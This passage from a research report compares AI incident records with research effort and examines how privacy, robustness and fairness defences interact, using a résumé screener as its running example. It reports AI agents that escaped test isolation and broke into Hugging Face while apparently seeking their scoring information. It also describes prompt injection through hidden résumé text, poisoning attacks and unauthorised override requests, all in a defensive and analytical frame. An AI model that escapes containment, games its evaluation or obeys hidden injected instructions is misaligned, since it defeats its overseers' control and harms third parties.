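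Three other analyses come closer to this report's subjects. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) classifies the 869 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. The database also publishes its own classification, which covers 988 incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) is a separate dataset of incidents in the news.

| Share of incidents | Rao and colleagues | AI Incident Database | *RiskNet* |
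|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 27%, with toxic content | At least 12% | Under 6% for unfair treatment |
| Privacy leaks | 7% | 8%, with attacks | 6% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 1% | 8%, with privacy leaks | 9% |
| Systems pursuing their own goals | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 6% |

The last row is the nearest match to a system acting against instructions. The AIID lists 261 incidents under system safety, but 253 of them involve systems that simply performed badly. At most eight belong to all the other types in that domain combined, which include pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and making decisions that nobody can explain. Unexplained decisions are probably rare in the records because complaints are usually about the decision itself and mention the missing explanation only as a detail.

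*RiskNet* ranks discrimination and attacks in the opposite order, so the ranking depends on the dataset. The ranking has also changed over time. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, found racial discrimination in 38 of 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, gender discrimination in 19, privacy problems in 12 and illegal or unethical use in 11. Deliberate misuse has since become the largest category, and reports of discrimination fell in 2025, according to TIME.

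### How many papers for each incident?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares AI incidents with security research. Of 359 papers on AI from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, more than 64% covered adversarial attacks or a category the study calls instruction tuning, and about a quarter covered methods of copying a model or reconstructing its training data. Of 319 incidents involving 47 AI companies, 26% were cases of discrimination and toxicity and 11% were privacy leaks, while model theft and adversarial examples together made up less than 10%.

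The mismatch is large, but one would expect that from security conferences, which focus on attackers. Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences allows a broader comparison. The table divides their totals by the incidents in the AIID's own classification, with red-teaming counted as work on attacks.

| Subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Incidents | Papers per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,778 | At least 115 | About 15 or fewer |
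| Privacy, and attacks on language models | 1,498 | 76 | About 20 |
| Alignment training and scalable oversight | 511 | At most 8 | About 64 or more |

Fairness has somewhat fewer papers per recorded incident than privacy and attacks. The gap would be wider if the count included attacks on image classifiers, which Silva and Oduro put in another category. But it disappears if red-teaming counts as alignment research, because the figure for privacy and attacks then falls to about 14. Either way, alignment has by far the most papers per incident, although people who say that AI security neglects bias usually say it neglects alignment too.

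This calculation is crude because the incidents go back further than the papers and one paper can be relevant to several kinds of harm. A larger problem is that some kinds of harm are more likely than others to be recorded in the database.

### Why incident counts mislead

Incidents usually reach a database only after a journalist covers them, and companies rarely disclose them voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and found that the companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. They also warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

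Incident counts also depend on where editors search. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news for cases that its editors had missed. More searching in one region adds incidents from there to the database, even if the region's AI systems haven't changed. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage while others shrink or come and go. A theme's share can fall because the harm became rarer or because journalists lost interest.

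Matching incidents to company filings greatly changes the mix of incident types in Allmendinger and colleagues' data. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that they could match, while system failures rise from 13% to 30%. Malicious use falls partly because nobody has identified a responsible organisation in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases, so a search that starts from companies can't find them.

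Discrimination is especially hard to report because it seldom shows in a single decision. Suppose a company screened 10,000 Black and 10,000 White applicants with equally good profiles, using a model with the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo. About 212 fewer Black applicants than White ones would get an interview. Each rejected applicant would see only their own rejection, which could have many causes. Finding the pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions, and usually only the company has the data to do that.

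Researchers create part of the record of AI harms when they test systems for discrimination. More fairness research can lead to more recorded discrimination, so it is circular to use that record to decide how much fairness research there should be.

Privacy leaks can stay hidden even longer, because membership inference requires no stolen file and the person whose record an attacker identifies may never find out. Piao and colleagues add that companies may fix security flaws quietly and that some attackers escape detection. Organisations' own reports differ from the press record. In figures that Wanyoike (2025) takes from Stanford's AI Index, attacks (56%) and privacy violations (55%) are ahead of bias (47%).

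The databases also count each event or continuing episode once, however many people it affects, so a fake video that deceives one family counts the same as a screening program that misjudges 100,000 applicants. MIT rates the severity of incidents, but Giudici and colleagues note that severity data in such databases is often noisy or missing.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that, because incidents are underreported, even a database that counts some of them more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound can show that a harm exists, but it can't rank harms. If there are at least 115 cases of discrimination and at least 70 privacy leaks, there could still be more leaks than cases of discrimination.

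### Three cases that cross the categories

A discrimination lawsuit against Workday concerns its automated decision system, though the claims have not been proved. The case is about bias, but the evidence also depends on explanation and privacy, because the applicants need to learn how the software reached its results, and anyone testing it needs to know their race, sex and age, which are sensitive data.

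Speech recognition, which doesn't make decisions itself, provides a better-documented example of unequal treatment. Allmendinger and colleagues include a 2020 study in which Stanford researchers tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and White speakers, matched by age and gender. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so word choice couldn't explain it.

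When speech recognition systems work worse on some kinds of speech than on others, an engineer might call it a robustness problem, while a fairness researcher would call it bias. MIT's scheme classifies it as unequal performance, separate from unfair discrimination, so a search for "discrimination" could miss it. If an employer scored transcripts of recorded interviews, the extra errors could easily lead to a discriminatory hiring decision. The figures are from 2020 and don't describe current products, but such cases are still hard to classify.

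In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with each other and, without any person planning it, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* puts their number at 1,200. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the test scored them.

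This was a security breach for Hugging Face, and the usual defences against intruders applied. It was also a failure of alignment and containment for OpenAI, because its own system broke in. Globaia counts the case as an incident under the OECD's definitions because the agents compromised real systems, and notes that those definitions cover harm before a system's wide release. Only 22 of the 988 incidents in the AIID are classed as occurring before deployment.

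Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules first classify a case by who drove the harm. It counts as malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to attack a system, and as a system failure if the system misbehaved on its own. A count of cyberattacks would therefore probably leave out the Hugging Face intrusion, even though it was a cyberattack. The intrusion also fits the narrower categories for a system that pursues its own goals and for harm from several agents interacting, so any single label would leave out something important.

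### Should research follow recorded harm?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) criticises AI companies for research that does not match documented harms, and uses lawsuits as a guide to what researchers should study first. One example is the litigation against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Rao and colleagues also want researchers to pay more attention to misuse, misinformation and discrimination.

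Rao and colleagues' evidence includes a comparison of incidents with 967 risks that researchers had listed in 43 published frameworks. Privacy and security made up 12% of the listed risks and 8% of the incidents. Misinformation made up 6% of the risks and 13% of the incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks and 4% of the incidents. But these percentages don't measure how many papers study each risk, because a framework may list a risk only once even if hundreds of papers study it.

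The main counterargument is that research should go where knowledge is short, and not where harm is most common. A paper helps only to the extent that new knowledge would prevent some of the harm:

benefit of research = size of the harm × share of it that new knowledge could prevent

Research can prevent more cases of a less common harm. Suppose there are 1,000 cases a year of a type of fraud that banks and the police already understand well, so further research would prevent only 1% of them. If there are also 200 cases of biased screening, and better tests would prevent 20% of those, research would prevent 10 cases of fraud and 40 of biased screening. Similarly, the 567 malicious incidents in MIT's data may be a reason for more enforcement rather than more papers.

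Researchers also need to start before a harm becomes common. Rao and colleagues defend the attention to social and environmental harms as "forward-looking", because such harms develop slowly and journalists are less likely to report them.

The history of attack research gives this argument some support. Piao and colleagues date the question of whether machine learning can be secure to 2006, and the first published attack that copied a model to 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they would accept reports of such attacks. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how hackers took over Instagram accounts in April 2026 by manipulating Meta's AI support assistant, after years of research on manipulating language models through their inputs.

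The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence. A funder who had followed incident counts before July 2026 would have concluded that alignment was heavily overstudied, and might have cut its funding shortly before agents broke into another company's systems. But the earlier research didn't prevent this case or the attack on Meta's assistant, so neither shows that the research did much good. Companies may not have applied what researchers already knew, or the research may not have answered the right questions.

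The argument also doesn't justify the current distribution of papers. If researchers studied what they knew least about, they would have little reason to publish the stream of small jailbreak variations that Rando complains about. They would probably also do more of the audits that Silva and Oduro found to be scarce, since researchers know little about how deployed systems treat people.

Bias and privacy leaks particularly merit research because the people they harm often can't detect them, so low incident counts in these areas may be a reason for more study. Audits can reduce harm as well as measure it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit that published how much several companies' error rates differed between groups, after which the companies narrowed the gaps.

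## Can a defence for privacy or robustness make bias or explanations worse?

A defence for privacy or robustness can make bias worse, though the effect varies a lot between datasets and models. Private training often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Tuning or using a large pre-trained model can shrink this difference and sometimes remove it. Training a model to withstand adversarial examples often protects some classes less well than others. Most of the evidence on explanations is about the reverse problem, where explanations help attackers recover private data.

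Researchers can easily miss these side effects when they study each subject separately. A team that works only on privacy may report a model's overall accuracy, which hardly changes if accuracy falls only for a small group.

### How private training works

Developers usually make a neural network differentially private with a method called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example. This change is the example's gradient, a list of numbers whose overall length shows how large a change the example calls for. The program averages the gradients and moves the model by a small multiple of the result. DP-SGD adds two steps before the averaging:

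1. The program compares each gradient's length with a fixed limit and shrinks any gradient that exceeds it. This is called clipping.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total.

In symbols:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit ÷ length of gradient)

average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ number of examples

Differentially private training limits how much one record can change the model and adds noise to hide a change of that size. Each round of training uses some of the privacy budget ε, so developers can't simply train for longer.

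Suppose the limit is 1, and a batch of 256 has 253 examples from a common group and 3 from a rare one. The model already handles the common group fairly well, so that group's gradients are short. For simplicity, assume that gradients within each group point the same way and that the noise has a typical size of 0.8 in any direction.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch | 253 | 3 |
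| Length of each gradient | 0.8 | 4 |
| Length after clipping | 0.8 | 1 |
| Group's total after clipping | 202.4 | 3 |
| Noise as a share of that total | 0.4% | 27% |

Clipping leaves the common group's gradients unchanged but cuts the rare group's to a quarter of their length. Without clipping, the rare group's total would be 12, and the noise would be only 7% of it. The problem tends to persist because clipping slows the model's progress on the rare group, so that group's errors and gradients stay large and continue to be clipped.

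Any differentially private method must lose some accuracy on very small groups. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one record can make a result at most 1.105 times as likely, so adding five can make it at most 1.105⁵, or about 1.65, times as likely. A model therefore can't learn much from a group of five.

### The first experiment

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, then compared the model's accuracy on 8s and 2s.

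| Training method | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but neither is private by itself. The large drop in accuracy came from combining them. At the end of private training, the gradients for the 8s still had a length of about 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

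The 8s made up less than 1% of the training images. In a population with the same proportions, a 20-point drop in accuracy on the 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in data about people. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a model that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, private training reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which were 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. In most of their tests, the groups with lower accuracy under ordinary training also lost the most accuracy under private training.

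### Which groups lose, and whether tuning helps

Later work confirmed that private training can reduce accuracy more for smaller groups. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that, in one case, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for the well-represented classes and 68 points for the underrepresented class. On two datasets about people, however, the smaller group didn't always lose more. Gradient length matters as well as group size, so a large group with complicated data can also lose more accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses simple networks mathematically and traces the unequal losses to clipping, imbalanced data and differences in the strength of each group's distinguishing features.

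Another possibility is that researchers had set up the private models badly. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training needn't harm fairness if developers choose settings such as the learning rate for the private model, instead of reusing those that suit ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets with ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each.

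Before tuning, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six datasets. Tuning removed the extra gap on one of these four (predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again), reduced it on another (predictions of income) and made no significant difference on the other two, both image datasets. Tuning also improved overall accuracy on all six. It is therefore worth doing, but a developer can't count on it to protect small groups. It also leaks some information about the training data, because the developer chooses the settings based on results on that data.

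Whether private training worsened bias also depended on the measure. On the income data, it widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank people. On the employment data, the opposite happened. A company could therefore test its privately trained model with one reasonable measure and miss harm that another would show.

Researchers have tried changing the method itself, with mixed results:

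- **Scaling every gradient by the same factor.** In the example above, the program would divide all the gradients by 4, so the rare group would keep its original share of the total. But its total would still be 3 and the noise would still be 27% of it. Demelius and colleagues found that a method of this kind sometimes helped and seldom did harm, but wasn't reliably fairer than standard DP-SGD.
- **Sampling the rare group more often.** *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports smaller gaps at the same level of privacy, but overall accuracy fell by about 8 points on a dataset of celebrity faces.
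- **Replacing DP-SGD.** In a method called PATE, many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels, and a new model learns from a noisy count of the votes. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a study in which PATE had less unequal effects than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

### Large pre-trained models

The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind's *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took a model pretrained on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. On one dataset, the private model had an AUC of 89.24%, compared with 89.97% for the same model fine-tuned without privacy. On another, the gaps between patients grouped by age, sex and race were no larger overall for the private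 model than for the ordinary one, although the comparison was noisier for small groups.

Berrada and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps in earlier work came from poor private models and aren't inherent in private training, since they found no extra gap when they trained smaller models from scratch with their improved method. But several features of the study made success more likely. The datasets were large, with 224,000 and 377,000 X-rays, and the main results used ε = 8, which protects a person only as long as an attacker can't narrow the candidates to fewer than 18 people. Berrada and colleagues say the result also holds at smaller ε. They measured gaps by AUC, which can miss gaps in accuracy, as Demelius and colleagues later showed. The privacy guarantee covers the X-rays but not the public images, some of which may show real people.

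Private training can widen gaps between groups, and often does when developers train a small model from scratch, but starting with a large pre-trained model and using plenty of data can prevent this. Berrada and colleagues advise developers to check for gaps in each new application, and say that a group may need to reach some minimum size before their result applies.

Private training might even reduce one kind of bias in language models. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) studied VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start, at ε = 2. They compared how likely each model found two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that doesn't. A score of 50 means no preference. On sentences that link jobs to "he" or "she", VaultGemma scored 50.25, while two ordinary Gemma models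 scored 58.84 and 62.12. They think DP-SGD weakens the model's memory of common associations between groups and stereotypes.

This advantage mostly disappeared in other tests. When the models wrote about men and women or Black and White people, the results were mixed. When they had to predict income or answer multiple-choice questions, none of them performed well enough for the fairness scores to mean much. The comparison also has no exact control. One of the ordinary models belongs to a newer family and the other has twice as many parameters, which could partly explain the lower stereotype scores. VaultGemma was also the only publicly available language model of its kind.

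### Side effects of other defences

In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected studies of how a defence against one risk affects others. They compared seven defences with eight risks and found no research on 14 of the 56 pairs. These are the harmful side effects that matter most here, with the number of studies they cite for each:

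| Defence | Side effect | Studies | What makes it better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Larger accuracy gaps between groups | 5 | Stricter privacy makes it worse |
| Adversarial training | Larger accuracy gaps between classes | 4 | Defending against larger changes makes it worse |
| Adversarial training | Easier membership inference | 2 | More training data reduces it |
| Fairness constraints | Easier membership inference | 2 | A larger model makes it worse |
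| Explanations | Easier membership inference | 4 | Fewer input attributes reduce it |
| Removing outliers | More bias against minorities | 1 | More training data makes it worse |

Duddu and colleagues mostly record whether a risk rises or falls, so the table shows where several studies agree but not how large the effects are. They propose overfitting and memorisation as common causes. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data, and memorises a record when its answer for that record depends on whether the record was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues used these causes to predict the outcome for two untested pairs, and report that their experiments confirmed the predictions.

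Adversarial training, as used by Mądry and colleagues, trains a classifier on deliberately altered inputs. This moves the boundary where its answer changes from one label to another away from the training records, so that a small change to a photograph no longer crosses it. Rare classes still end up less robust than common ones. The gap appeared in different kinds of data and network, and neither a larger model nor more data removed it, so it looks firmer than the effect of private training. But these classes are often kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, and fairness researchers would call the gap bias only if it were between groups of people.

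Adversarial training also weakens privacy. The model has to fit altered copies of its training records as well as the originals, so it memorises more about them. This increases the difference between its responses to records it has seen and its responses to records it hasn't, and membership inference detects that difference.

Fairness constraints can also weaken privacy. Suppose a résumé screener wrongly rejects too many qualified applicants from a small group, and its developers require equal error rates across groups. The model has few examples from this group, so it may meet the requirement by memorising some of them. An attacker can then tell more easily that those people's résumés were in the training data, and the extra risk falls on the group that the developers wanted to help. Only two studies support this, and their findings may apply only to equal error rates. A different constraint,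 demographic parity, can protect privacy by making it harder to infer someone's race from the model's output. One study found the opposite, but only when the attacker knew the developers' fairness method and its settings.

Explanations reveal information by design. Some show how much each attribute influenced the decision, from which an attacker can infer how close the applicant is to the model's decision boundary. Others show a rejected applicant what would have changed the result, such as two more years of experience, which makes the model easier to copy. The riskiest kind shows the past records that most influenced the decision. If a screener explained a rejection by displaying three earlier résumés, it would disclose them. Removing attributes from the explanation wouldn't solve this, because the explanation consists of the records themselves.

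It is less clear whether private or adversarial training makes explanations worse. Duddu and colleagues treat explanations as a defence against bias, not as something other defences can damage, so their comparison doesn't cover the question. One of their findings suggests adversarial training may help, because it makes models' gradients easier to interpret. The same gradients also help an attacker reconstruct the training data.

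### Attacks that create bias

Tuovinen and Halunen give the example of a saboteur who poisons training data to create bias, and Duddu and colleagues cite four studies of such attacks on models with fairness constraints. Some of the attacks skew the mix of records in the training data, while others strengthen the link between a sensitive attribute, such as race, and the labels.

A fairness constraint can give an attacker more influence over a model, because developers have to estimate error rates for small groups from few records. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in every group, and one group has only 100 qualified applicants in the training data. An attacker adds 25 fake résumés to this group, all labelled as qualified and strong enough for the model to accept. The group's measured error rate falls to 20 out of 125, or 16%. To make the groups equal again, the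 model could reject 25 of the 125, all of them real applicants, which would raise the error rate for real applicants to 25%. In a group with 10,000 qualified applicants, the same fake résumés would also lead to five more rejections, but the error rate for real applicants would rise only to 20.05%.

Developers can defend against poisoned training data by removing outliers, records that look unlike the rest. But genuine records from a small group can look unusual too, so the filter may remove them and leave the model with even fewer examples of that group. In the single study that provides evidence for this, the filter removed more minority records when there was more training data, which made the bias worse. When developers clean hiring data, a filter meant to stop an attacker from creating bias could therefore create it instead.

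### Combining several defences

A company that needs privacy, robustness and fairness has to combine defences, and researchers have only recently built tools for testing combinations. *Amulet* (2025), a software library, separates the question of whether two defences weaken each other from the question of whether one defence increases a risk it wasn't meant to address. Earlier work had mostly tested two defences at a time, so *Landseer* (2026) provides a framework for testing larger combinations.

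Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, ran the largest of these comparisons on language models. They took six models and six defences. Two defences reduced harmful answers, two made a model forget particular information and two reduced stereotypes. They applied one defence and then another with a different purpose, and measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid:

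share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (risk at the start − risk after the first)

On a small Llama model, for example, safety training cut the rate of harmful answers to 46.7%. A privacy defence then raised it to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the improvement.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the protection from the first. This happened most often when the first defence was for fairness, in 30 of 48 cases, compared with 18 of 48 for safety and 9 of 48 for privacy.

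A form of adversarial training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests weakened fairness most clearly. When applied after a fairness defence, it undid between 19% and 72% of the reduction in stereotypes in all 12 combinations. The privacy defences were much less consistent, and weakened fairness in 13 of 24 combinations. The effects also depended on the order of the defences. On the small Llama model, one privacy defence undid 31% of the benefit of earlier safety training, but when the privacy defence came first, the safety training slightly strengthened it.

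Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance could explain some of the conflicts, particularly those where the second defence undid less than 1% of the benefit. They measured bias by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and other sentences. Tenorio and colleagues found that gains on such tests often don't carry over to what a model writes, and losses may not either. The consistent result for adversarial training is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might not mean users see more stereotypes.

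Meng and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflict between defences. While applying the second defence, they penalised changes inside the model that worked against the first. On six conflicting combinations, this preserved more of the first defence's protection and kept some of the second's benefit. However, they tested only pairs. A developer who wants one defence of each kind can choose among eight sets of three and apply each set in six orders, which makes 48 sequences for every model.

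## What should practitioners do when the literature is uneven?

People who build, secure or audit an AI system should rank its risks by who could be harmed and how badly, then look for tests in whichever field studies each risk. The number of papers on a risk is a poor guide to how much it matters. Studies of practitioners also suggest that researchers who publish attacks often assume access that real attackers don't have, and that few teams run the bias tests that already exist.

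### How teams handle fairness

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people from 23 countries who work on AI projects. Their invitations didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it.

Sixteen of the 26 practitioners left fairness out when they weighed a model's performance and usability against deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put new features ahead of fairness, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake".

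Only three of the papers measured fairness with metrics that compare groups, such as demographic parity. Eleven relied on ordinary performance scores, and twelve did little or no evaluation. One paper treated a model for Covid-19 data as fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but a model can reach that accuracy and still do much worse on a small group.

When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness difficult, twelve people named problems with data, such as having too few records from some groups or no permission to see the records. Only four mentioned unclear definitions or metrics. The conflict between fairness formulas therefore seems to trouble practitioners less than it does researchers, though people who never measure fairness would have little reason to notice it.

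The sample is small, and some participants worked on subjects such as remote sensing, where bias against people may rarely come up. None listed hiring as their field. The interviews show that teams neglect fairness in many kinds of project, but not how common this is.

Practitioners already had trouble with data in 2019, when Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 of them and surveyed 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues, researchers at the time focused on metrics and on algorithms that remove bias, while practitioners prioritized collecting data and auditing systems with limited demographic information. Tests that swap the names on a résumé partly avoid the lack of demographic information, because the tester chooses the names.

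### How published attacks compare with real ones

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 industry AI practitioners about who could access their models and data. They compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require. These attacks include poisoning training data, altering inputs, copying a model and membership inference.

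Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, but that researchers had often assumed attackers have more access than they usually do. Companies generally let people query a model and see its output, or give them no access at all. Many published attacks need thousands of queries or control over a large part of the training data. Most published poisoning attacks would require an outsider to change more than 1% of a company's data. Some attacks need very little access, though, so Grosse and colleagues still think companies need defences.

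An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that attacks with altered inputs and poisoned data happened, but less often than ordinary security incidents. Both surveys are too old to provide much evidence about attacks on language models.

The newest survey is too small to fill the gap or support much of a conclusion. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background made no significant difference. The result is plausible, and they cite an earlier study of 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers lacked the skills to secure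 their systems.

Better evidence comes from looking at what attackers send. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. In the dataset that covers more years, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

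More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden extra skills, experience or similar content. The rest contained hidden instructions to the model, such as to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Researchers have mostly studied instructions, and detectors designed for them did badly when Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found 5 of the 100 and another found 7. The third found 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 résumés without hidden text.

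Applicants were hiding keywords in their résumés in 2019, before many companies used language models for screening. Most of what Zhang and colleagues call prompt injection may therefore be an old trick for fooling keyword searches. The trick can still work on a newer system that extracts text the same way.

The 1% figure is approximate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the flagged résumés were innocent. They describe 1% as a lower bound because the detector also misses some, but they checked only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither of their two detectors flagged. They found no hidden text in those 100, which is consistent with up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés containing it, or some 1,800 more. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which uses both detectors in its products. The comparison with other detectors used only hidden text that these two had already caught.

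### Two mistakes in reading the literature

The main mistake is to treat the number of papers on a risk as a measure of its likelihood or severity. If the résumé figures hold elsewhere, a company with 10,000 applications should expect about 100 with hidden text, and only 4 to 10 of those would contain instructions. A security team that took its priorities from published research would prepare for the applications with instructions and could miss the other 90 or more.

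A rough estimate of a risk needs three numbers:

expected harm = chance that it happens × people affected × harm to each person

The three numbers don't include the number of papers or the number of recorded incidents, which misses much of the discrimination. A large literature still helps, because it gives a company more tests to run and better estimates of the three numbers.

Counts of published advice can mislead in the same way. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies of the hidden problems that build up when developers take shortcuts. They compiled 34 guidelines, 26 on security and 8 on safety. An engineer who works through the list could easily spend three times as long on security without anyone having judged it three times as important.

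Practitioners can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that no methods exist for bias or explanations because a security review says little about them. *Security Risks of Large Language Models* (Diaz Parra, 2026) reviews 45 journal articles and lists threats such as data poisoning, prompt injection, privacy leaks and model copying. A company that used this as its full list of risks would have no reason to test for discrimination. Yet fairness research is plentiful, and software for such tests is free. One person interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues calculated several group metrics with the Fairlearn toolkit. Another used LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each attribute contributed to a decision. Eleven interviewees used no technique for promoting fairness.

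Before deciding that there is no method, a team should search in the vocabulary of the field that studies the problem. For example, searching for "disparate impact", a legal and statistical term for a rule that hurts one group more than another, will turn up work that searching for "AI security" won't. The team may still find that the methods need data it doesn't have, as practitioners in Holstein and colleagues' study did. That problem has different solutions, such as asking applicants to volunteer the information and storing it separately.

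### The job screener, risk by risk

Suppose a company is about to use a résumé screener it trained on old applications and recruiters' ratings. For each risk, the table lists the people it would harm, the field that studies it, and a decision that testing cannot settle.

| Risk | Who is harmed | Main literature | Decision for a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Past applicants in the training data | Privacy and security | Data protection officer: whether to keep old applications, and how much accuracy to give up for privacy |
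| Manipulated application | Honest applicants and the company | Security | Head of recruitment: what happens to someone whose résumé has hidden text |
| Biased ranking | Applicants from the group it disfavours | Fairness | Personnel director, with legal advice: which measure to use and how large a gap to accept |
| Misaligned objective | Good candidates whom recruiters overlook, and the company | Alignment, and studies of hiring | Manager of the job in question: what makes a good employee |
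| Unexplained rejection | Rejected applicants | Explainability | Recruiter in charge of the case: whether the reason is true and good enough to send |

A company should record who decides whether to accept a risk, what they decide and why, because an auditor would otherwise find it hard to learn this later. Ten of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements.

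There is little evidence that anyone has used membership inference against a hiring system. An applicant usually learns only whether they got an interview, and can't submit thousands of résumés, so the attack would be difficult unless the company shows its ratings to outsiders. Ordinary theft of the stored applications is probably more likely, so the company should first check who can open those files.

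An organization that trains its own model can test for membership inference more reliably than most researchers can, because it knows what is in the training data. Before training, it can set aside 1,000 records at random, then check whether an attack can tell them from 1,000 records used in training. Choosing at random avoids the flaw that Meeus and colleagues found in tests on language models. Even if this attack does no better than guessing, another might succeed. Differential privacy limits all such attacks, though it can reduce accuracy for small groups.

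The evidence is strongest for manipulated applications. A company can test for them by adding hidden text to sample résumés and checking whether the rating rises. Roy and colleagues found that instructions hidden in résumés could succeed about 96% of the time, but less than 6% when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the company's own instructions. That separation won't stop an applicant who hides a list of false skills, because the list reads like any other part of a résumé. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would catch both hidden instructions and hidden skills. The cheaper of Zhang and colleagues' detectors does something similar in just over a second per résumé, for about a hundredth of a cent.

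The company shouldn't reject flagged applicants automatically. Of 100 flagged résumés, about 14 would be innocent, usually because of decorative text or fragments that a file converter left behind. Someone should look at each one.

Attackers can also work inside the company. Roy and colleagues had unauthorized users ask the screener to waive a requirement or shortlist someone regardless. These requests succeeded about 65% of the time without protection and 1% of the time when the prompt stated who was allowed to make them. Banning such requests for everyone would be the wrong fix, since a personnel administrator may have the authority to make an exception.

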